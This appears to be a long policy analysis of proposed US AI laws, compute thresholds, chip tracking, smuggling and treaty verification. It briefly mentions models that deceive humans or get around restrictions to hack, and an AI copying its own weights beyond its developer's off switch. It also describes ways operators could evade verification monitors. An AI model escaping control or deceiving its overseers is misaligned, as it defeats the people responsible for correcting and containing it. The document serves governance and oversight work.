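Reason's charge that the bill would outlaw existing AI is best supported by the bill's list of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. The sponsors' description of current models fits at least two of them, since they also said these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

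The sponsors could answer that they mean to stop dangerous systems that already exist. Reason also complains that the bill punishes what a system could do rather than what it has done, but many sensible laws do the same. For example, keeping nerve gas in a garage is illegal even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

The better objection is that a precursor trait is harder to identify than nerve gas, which has a chemical formula. A chemist can test a flask for sarin, but an engineer cannot be sure before a training run whether the model will "greatly" accelerate research, and two experts might disagree afterwards. Because recklessness could bring 20 years in prison, cautious engineers would avoid anything close to the line, and a defendant could plausibly argue in court that the line was too vague to enforce. The 10^25 threshold avoids this vagueness, though it is only a rough guide to danger.

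Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the existing bill, which uses the term once and does not define it. A workable version would have to distinguish an AI that runs a research programme from one that helps an engineer fix a bug, and companies now use AI for nearly everything in between.

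### Acting before harm or after it

These proposals would let officials act at very different stages.

| | When officials could act | A company with no outside users |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | When Commerce sees a security risk | Covered only where foreigners, such as staff, have access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Not covered |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Before release | Has to cooperate with federal testing, but can keep using its system |
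| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before and during development | Covered |

If officials wait for an incident before acting, they know something has gone wrong, so they are less likely to shut down a harmless product, and a court can examine what happened. Waiting may be acceptable if a model has damaged a company's network, because a shutdown order can still prevent the next attack. The order would come too late if the incident is an epidemic or an AI that has already copied itself to other countries.

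Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, and the size of the possible harm determines how weak it can reasonably be. Suppose that stopping a model costs society C, and that a catastrophe would cost H. If p is the probability that stopping the model prevents the catastrophe, the order is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

If a shutdown costs $2 billion and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the shutdown is justified once the probability of the catastrophe it would prevent exceeds 0.2%. This is a good argument for giving the government power to act early, but also for limiting that power, because nobody can measure a probability of 0.2% for a new model, and an official who wanted to shut down a disfavoured company could always assert one. In June, the government and Anthropic examined what seems to have been the same jailbreak, and one described a cyberweapon while the other described routine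 debugging.

The Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider making companies prepare measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one ability, for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But the power to issue orders begins only after an incident has occurred. Some supporters seem to have expected that power to begin earlier. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

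Congress could let an AI regulator suspend a model for a short time on credible evidence, and require it to persuade a court or an independent panel before extending the suspension. American judges already do something similar with temporary restraining orders, which they can issue before the other side has had a hearing and which normally expire within 14 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something broadly compatible just before the June order. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

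A short-term order would be much less disruptive than a permanent ban, but it would help only if officials heard about the danger in time, and under current reporting laws they often would not.

### What no order can recall

These proposals work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Anthropic could obey the June order in hours because every customer's request went through servers it controlled. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model. The Kill Switch Act might cover a large cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting such a model, but it would not cover a small host or a hobbyist. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further by making it a crime to possess a banned system, though police would still have to find the copies.

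Stolen weights raise the same difficulty, except that the thief has usually broken the law already and may work for a foreign government. An order could force the developer to shut down its own copy, but this might make things worse if defenders were using that copy to find and repair flaws the thief could exploit. The developer's off switch would also not work on an AI that had copied its own weights to outside servers. The Kill Switch Act treats unauthorised access to the weights as an incident, which could give some warning, but if a copy had already left, the remedy would be to search for it.

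A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, even if the model never leaves its developer's servers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. Cutting off access stops a rival from collecting more answers, but if it already has enough, it can still use them to train an imitation.

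American orders also have little power over a developer abroad. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations outside the United States where the law permits, and the US could restrict a foreign company's access to American customers or to chips, but it could not make a laboratory in Beijing stop training. The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore have the new department work with the State Department on an international ban. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, is working with legislators in several countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and British lawmakers have discussed one. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has described superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

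## Can the chips used for advanced AI be tracked?

Officials can stop a training run only if they know where it is happening. Most proposals for finding one start with the chips, because people can copy data and algorithms in seconds but have to buy, ship and house every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, reports that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. The chips also need a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the server and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 uses roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes.

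Electricity use reveals only large sites. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, the same as three home car chargers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how satellites could detect the heat from a large data centre, but also how its operator could hide it by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or placing the data centre inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. They prefer to track the chips, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and because an operator could spread one training run across several small sites. But a lost chip is hard to find again because, unlike uranium, it gives off no radiation, and from a distance it looks like any other computer. Tracking therefore works best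 if it starts at the factory and continues without a gap.

The main methods differ in what they can establish and in how much an operator has to reveal.

| Method | What it can show | What the operator reveals | Ready in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sales and transfers | Who is supposed to have each chip | Purchases and sites | Yes, within about a year |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting chips, and for what stated purpose | Its customer list | Yes |
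| Counts and seals | That the declared chips are on site | The size and layout of the data centre | Yes, if inspectors can get in |
| Timed replies | That a chip is within some distance of a server | The chip's rough location | Partly, but perhaps not against a hostile state |
| Monitoring or limiting data flows | Whether chips are taking part in a large training run, or could | Little if inspectors only limit the flow, but possibly models and data if they record it | Limits nearly, recording no |
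| Re-running declared work | That a job was what the operator said | Code, data and weights, to a computer both sides trust | No |

### Registers and customer checks

Under a chip register, every owner would tell a regulator which chips it has and where they are, and would name the buyer whenever it sold one. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set this up in less than a year. New chips would be fairly easy to include, since the few companies that make them could file the first entry for each. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to include. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

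Owners can also lie to a register, so officials would need to check it against other sources, and Wasil and colleagues suggest customs and banking records. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, it probably has an undeclared one. Smugglers can evade this check by using shell companies, and a country that makes its own chips leaves no customs record of them. The register would also have to cover the factories' customers. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for chip controls, says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was investigated after its chips were found in a processor sold by Huawei, which American rules bar from buying them.

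A register of chip owners doesn't include people who rent chips, so cloud companies have to check their customers. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), the US Commerce Department introduced a rule on 19 November that requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the department's usual scale, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, that many chips could do about 10^25 operations in a year, which is the size of training run at which the EU's extra duties begin.

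The rule will work only if the data centre knows who its customer really is. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends software that searches company filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted firm. She also suggests checking whether a customer's stated purpose fits its line of business. A furniture importer that orders a thousand AI chips, for example, should get a follow-up call. These checks are inexpensive, already exist and are good at catching careless buyers. But an intelligence service can set up a company with convincing paperwork, or several companies that each rent slightly less than the limit.

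### Counting chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the register. They do not have to check every chip. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 and has secretly sold 500 of them. If inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about:

1 − 0.95^n

Checking a sample of 60 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of detecting the loss. If the operator has sold only 100 chips, they need to check about 300 for the same confidence. They would have to check about 1,700 to detect the loss of 16, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. A quick visit can therefore detect large-scale smuggling but would probably miss a small theft.

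A count also shows only what was there that day. Between visits, inspectors could rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. Nuclear treaties provide precedents for this kind of monitoring, which needs no new technology. But inspectors must have permission to enter, and operators worry that an inspector might steal secrets. Avellar considers visits too expensive for routine use and would keep them for the riskiest exports. Live video tours are cheaper, but an operator could stage one or generate the footage with AI.

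### Timing a chip's reply

A smuggler could easily falsify a chip's report of its own location, but it is much harder to falsify the time that a signal takes to travel. In a location check, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so:

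maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum and network equipment adds its own delay. A cautious regulator would still use the 1,500-kilometre limit, since a radio link can be faster than fibre.

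No part of mainland China is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, so a chip that replied to a server there within 10 milliseconds could not be on the mainland. A reply that fast to a server in Hanoi would not rule out the mainland, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away. The regulator therefore needs servers close to the chips, and can combine results from several of them to narrow down a chip's location.

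An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast enough reply can prove that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply can't prove that the chip is in China, because the delay might come from a congested network rather than smuggling. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in a warehouse. Avellar would use timing as a first check and order a video tour or a visit when the result looked odd.

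MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work explains that a well-resourced attacker might extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location. A computer in Singapore could then reply to the server on behalf of a chip in Beijing. Without the key, forwarding the server's message through an accomplice in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because the message would still have to travel to the chip and back. The smuggler would have to extract the key from every chip, unless a design flaw exposed many keys at once. Scher and Thiergart could not establish how well the H100 protects its key, and they suspect that existing chips are not secure against the most capable states.

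The method is nearly ready for use against ordinary smugglers. Developers have demonstrated it on H100s (Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described Nvidia's own version as an optional software update. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", the newer companies that buy its chips and rent them out (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

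Nvidia's location-tracking tool covers more than 100,000 chips and combines reply times with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions of chips in existence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the tool's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is normally enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish an approved data centre from a warehouse across town. Nvidia says the tool can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine and unaltered only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the older H100.

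### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling is the best available test of whether a government can track them. The results so far are poor. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, so even the scale of the smuggling is highly uncertain.

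Individual cases suggest that the smuggling trade is large. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026, says that the Justice Department charged three people in March with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or fewer if the shipments included newer chips or whole servers. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

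The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for stopping this. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the same think tank. It may have hired more since, but Avellar reported in July 2026 that a small budget and outdated technology were still holding it back. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which she thinks would not fully close the gap. She therefore proposes that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking. That would save the government money, but an exporter loses a sale when it finds that a customer is a smuggler.

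Congress is now close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips use a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has diverted them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options, including periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timed location checks. The department would choose among them, so the law might not lead to any location checks.

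The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the opposite. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, but its announcement two weeks later makes his account easy to believe.

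The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the way for Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated defence bill, published on 8 December, includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), but as of 9 December both chambers still had to vote on it. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, so if the negotiators kept that deadline, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027.

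In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits when inspections should be random or at very short notice. She is right about searches for undeclared chips, since an operator with a week's warning could move them elsewhere. Warning is less useful to an operator whose chips have already gone to China, because the operator would have to bring them back or find convincing substitutes.

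The more important limitation is that the Act covers only exports. The US government would learn very little from it about clusters inside the United States, where the leading American companies do much of their training, and nothing about chips Huawei designs and has made in China. Avellar nevertheless sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods that could later support a wider agreement on AI. A tracking system that fails against commercial smugglers would certainly not work against a state.

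### What are the chips doing?

Even if every chip were where its owner said it was, an inspector would not know whether it was answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. This is harder to check than location, which an inspector can confirm by reading serial numbers without learning any secrets. The same chip can do either job, and the most direct way to tell which it is doing is to look at the code and data, which the operator wants to hide.

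Inspectors could instead monitor power consumption and network traffic, which tend to follow different patterns in training and ordinary use. They could learn to recognise these patterns if the operator let them watch some sample jobs. This might work well with an honest company, but a dishonest one that knew what the inspectors were measuring could disguise its training by slowing it down or running useless calculations alongside it. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that power readings would be enough to catch a determined state.

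A more promising sign is the amount of data that passes between chips. When many chips train a model together, each group works on different examples, and the groups must repeatedly combine the changes they calculate for the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, each exchange is about 2 terabytes. By comparison, a group of 128 chips writing 100,000 words a second would send out less than a megabyte of text a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting the chips within a group communicate freely but restricting the group's connection to the outside, so that it can answer questions but cannot usefully join a large training run.

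If inspectors limit each group to 10 megabytes a second, one 2-terabyte exchange would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, and a training run that needs 10,000 exchanges would take more than 60 years. The inspectors never see any code, and the restriction needs only small changes to existing equipment. They would still need access to the building to check that nobody had added another cable.

However, that calculation assumes the cheat uses ordinary methods. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with 500 times fewer exchanges and little loss of quality. If this worked equally well at a large scale, the exchanges in the example would take less than seven weeks. Inspectors could lower the limit, but that would soon affect customers who send long documents or video. In much of today's training, a model also attempts problems repeatedly while a program rewards the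 good attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers.

Inspectors could record the traffic between chips instead of limiting it. A July 2025 study by Baker and colleagues describes network taps, devices that copy this traffic and that both sides have examined. Software would then check whether the data matched the job the operator had declared. A tap would give much better evidence than a power meter, but it might also capture the model itself, so the data would have to be analyzed on a machine from which neither side could take anything. Nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

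The most thorough method is to repeat some of the work:

1. The operator keeps a log of every job, with its code, data, starting point and result, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log so that it cannot change the entries later.
2. The inspectors choose some entries at random.
3. A separate cluster that both sides trust runs those jobs again and compares the results.
4. The inspectors add up the computing that all the logged jobs should have needed, and compare it with what the data centre could have done in that time.

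As with missing chips, if 5% of the entries are false, checking a sample of 60 will expose at least one about 95% of the time, provided that re-running a job reliably reveals whether its entry is false. Reliable detection is difficult because the same job can give slightly different results on the same chips when they add numbers in a different order. An operator might also design a fake job that reproduces perfectly but uses less computing than it appears to, leaving some for another use.

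Small errors in the final step matter a lot. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 96% of them, the remaining 288,000 are enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a training run a fortieth of that size. In two and a half months, the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough to exceed the treaty's absolute limit of 10^24 operations.

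The equipment for re-running the work would be fairly cheap. To repeat 1% of the work of 100,000 chips at the same pace, inspectors would need about 1,000 chips. Those would have cost about $31 million in 2025, compared with $3.1 billion for the chips being checked. Getting two rival governments to trust the shared equipment would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Both governments would be sending it their most valuable models, so each would need to be convinced that the other had not hidden a back door in it.

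### How long would it take to build?

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so soon, provided they had strong political support and let inspectors in. But they found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. In November 2024, they estimated that building secure location checks into new chips was at least two years away. A quicker alternative is to enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small monitoring processor. Opening the case might destroy the chip. They estimated that developing this for location checks would take one or two years, and that manufacturing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. They set a demanding standard, under which cheating should make a prohibited training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long.

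*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. It reaches this conclusion even though it assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will want to keep their uses of AI secret. Its main scheme requires special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

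Baker and colleagues drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts, and found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. They think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check on one another. Three of these rely on chips, taps and sensors, and a determined state could probably get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, which are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. The scheme would be expensive, partly because it requires making and installing the sensors, building the trusted clusters and, in some versions, replacing insecure chips.

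The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors and mainly assess designs on paper. Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is an author of both the Oxford report and the July 2025 study. Experts can say whether a tap seems feasible, but finding out whether it is secure would require trying to defeat a working one. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and trial attacks.

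Judging by Nvidia's tool, location checks have developed roughly on schedule since 2024, at least for catching smugglers, but there is no comparable product for checking what chips are computing. The five years in the Oxford estimate begin only when governments start serious work. If they started now, they could have a register and regular inspections by the end of 2027, but might not have a dependable way to check how chips are being used until about 2031.

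## What if dangerous AI needs little computing power?

Tracking chips helps only if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Training a leading model from scratch still takes many chips, but developers keep finding more efficient methods. They can also spread a training run over many small sites, or improve a model after its main training. Others can download a model that a company has already trained.

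### More efficient training

By most estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls between twofold and sixtyfold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a lower rate, about 1.6-fold, when the training data and model size stay the same. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take nearly ten years to come within the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. At tenfold a year, the best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho, it would take two years.

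The two figures measure different things, since Ho includes gains from better data. A secret project could use better data too, so his broader measure matters more to a regulator, although it is less certain. Ho describes an early case in which a small language model learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its ability with 3% of the training compute.

At the speed assumed in earlier examples, the 16 H100 chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. The leading models of early 2025 took between 50 and 500 times as many to train. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls tenfold a year, a hidden cluster of this size could match those models between late 2026 and late 2027, or between 2028 and 2030 if it falls threefold a year. The cluster would be matching old models in either case, so this is a small part of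 the problem for now, but it gets worse every year.

Better algorithms may help small clusters less than these rates imply, but the evidence comes from tiny experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, an amount of computation that a single H100 can do in under half a minute.

### Training across many small sites

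Training methods that let chips exchange data less often also let them work together from different buildings. In one run over the internet, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Large companies can use these methods to link their own data centres, which are easy to see anyway. The greater worry is that a developer could hide a run among sites that are each too small to register, or divide it between several cloud companies so that each piece stays below a reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that the cloud companies would struggle to notice this without sharing information.

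In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated such an evasion and found that a well-funded developer could exceed the compute thresholds in the draft treaty and the EU's AI Act while keeping every site within the treaty's 16-chip allowance. The cost rises steeply for larger runs, partly because copies of a model that train separately diverge, and combining them wastes much of the work. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, such as a decentralised run that produced a model with 72 billion parameters (weights), compared with 2.8 trillion in the best open-weight model.

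Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found in December 2025 that decentralised training was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at the frontier. But it concluded that decentralised developers were unlikely to gather frontier levels of compute this decade.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a sceptic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would therefore require total control of the world's networked computers. That objection would be decisive if ordinary laptops were enough, but at present an evader still has to buy many specialised chips. A chip register could reveal those purchases even if satellites missed the buildings. Rahman would also limit the memory of unregistered clusters, because a large model needs enough memory to hold it. Barnett suggests asking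 internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though he expects that competent evaders could disguise them. Spreading out a training run is therefore mainly a danger where governments have lost track of the chips, and the smuggling estimates suggest that they have already lost track of many thousands.

### Capability gained after training

A model first learns from a huge collection of text, which is called pretraining. Post-training follows, and includes training the model to solve problems by trial and error. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, training models to reason in this way improved them as much as the transformer design had, at least on some benchmarks. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A law that ranked models' danger by training compute would have rated GPT-4.5 as more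 dangerous than GPT-5.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in post-training. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3 was 0.9% better than the average model on a ranking based on users' own tasks, while K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better. A government that had tested K3 in July would have had outdated results by October.

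A model can also do more if it runs for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens, could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent about $85 on 100 million tokens from a model of similar ability, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, ten million tokens would cost less than $10.

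The draft treaty addresses part of this problem by also banning the use of more than 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune an existing model. But 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in about six months. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only with a huge amount of extra computing power at run time, it would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. This argument covers extreme cases but not a tripling that costs a few dollars. For compute thresholds, this is probably a more urgent problem than better algorithms. The obvious remedy is to keep testing a model for as long as people use it, which is possible only if somebody still controls it.

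### Open-weight models as a clock

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody controls it. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones therefore roughly indicates how long it could be enough to control only the leading closed developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI have made similar comparisons for hacking.

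| When | Ability | How far open models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), or 177 for the best American model (Amazon's Ergo) | Raschka |

Raschka's figure grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

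If a company releases a closed model with a dangerous new ability in December, then on this evidence a comparable model could first become available for anyone to download between March and July. California's large developers report on their internal models every three months, and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months. A dangerous ability found only in a closed model at the time of one report could therefore be freely downloadable before the next.

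The June order against Anthropic shows how quickly such a control can lose its effect. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher general score than Fable 5, one of the two models the order covered. If the order had stayed in force, people around the world could have downloaded a higher-scoring model less than five months after the order began, though that model would not necessarily have been as good at hacking, which was the government's concern.

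These lags depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites an index on which that model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 in October. An average lag also cannot predict how long a sudden jump will take to copy. AISI says its results do not show whether open models will repeat the large gains in hacking that two closed models made in April.

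The figures also leave out unreleased models. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, a government that learns of it when training ends has six months to prepare instead of three. If the leading companies stop releasing their strongest models, the published lag will shrink even though the real lag is growing.

A downloadable model may also be too big to run at home. 问舟 calculates that even a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s have only 1.28 terabytes in total, though some newer chips have more. But a criminal can rent bigger machines or use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

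Open models can be dangerous even when they are behind the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a safety group's test. Moonshot was more careful with K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write attacks before publishing the weights. That seems better than training a model to refuse, which AISI says users can often undo. But someone with the weights might be able to train the ability back in.

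Open-weight models are the biggest of these problems in the near term, but the best ones still come from companies with large clusters, so they do not show that training now needs little computing power. A government could require those companies to test their models before publishing them, but many of the companies are Chinese. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It might take longer if Chinese developers could no longer train on the answers of new American models. Controls on a few American companies can therefore delay dangerous AI by months, while controls on every company able to train such a model might last for years, until better algorithms let everyone else train one too.

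### Monitoring the research itself

Better methods can defeat a limit on chips, so the draft treaty would also restrict research. Scher's June 2026 paper examines how governments could check that others were complying.

The treaty distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which people may do under monitoring. Scher leaves the exact boundary open. Banned work would probably include attempts to make general-purpose AI more capable, and might include designing better AI chips or methods for decentralised training. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop improving their models but could keep selling access to existing ones.

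AI research is hard to monitor because researchers can develop many new methods on a handful of chips. But methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important give their full benefit only at scale. A secret group could invent a training method in an office, but it would need a much larger cluster to learn whether the method was worth using. Scher would therefore have inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors would not find the secret group this way, but they would stop it from exploiting its discovery on the world's largest clusters.

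The scarcity of experts also helps inspectors. Barnett points out that others might notice if a government recruited the best experts for a secret programme. This advantage disappears if AI can do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. Scher suggests preventing such models from existing, for instance by limiting code to 5% of their training data. It may already be getting too late for this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and coding is a large part of AI research, though not all of it.

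Of Scher's 28 measures, 8 are aimed at secret projects, 12 at declared organisations, 5 at monitored chips and 3 at stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. For secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which governments could start using immediately. For declared organisations, Scher prefers software that reads code and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors don't see the rest.

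If a government adopted all of these measures, they would take up much of a researcher's working life. She would face the recording software, interviews, polygraphs and sting operations mentioned earlier, and she would also have to register her plans before starting a project and submit her results before publishing them. She might have to work in a secure room without her phone, and she would periodically sign a statement that she knew of no banned research. Scher does not recommend the whole list and says that some measures may prove undesirable. Many people with security clearances already accept similar conditions, but unlike most AI researchers, they chose jobs that involved state secrets.

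### Objections to restricting research

Reviewing papers before publication would give officials the power to suppress ideas. Scher cites American precedents, including a law that makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone thinks of them. But in 1979 the US government stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI methods have many more peaceful uses than bomb designs, and Scher concedes that they are often "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". The best reply is that a restriction can be useful even if it is temporary or some methods leak out. If it cuts research effort by nine-tenths, the weakest effect Scher expects, new methods should arrive more slowly.

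The harm to legitimate science is easier to show. In September, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that academics could study in full, with public code, experiments and training logs. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November. Judging by the model's size and the amount of training data, the run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the treaty's absolute limit. AISI also notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights.

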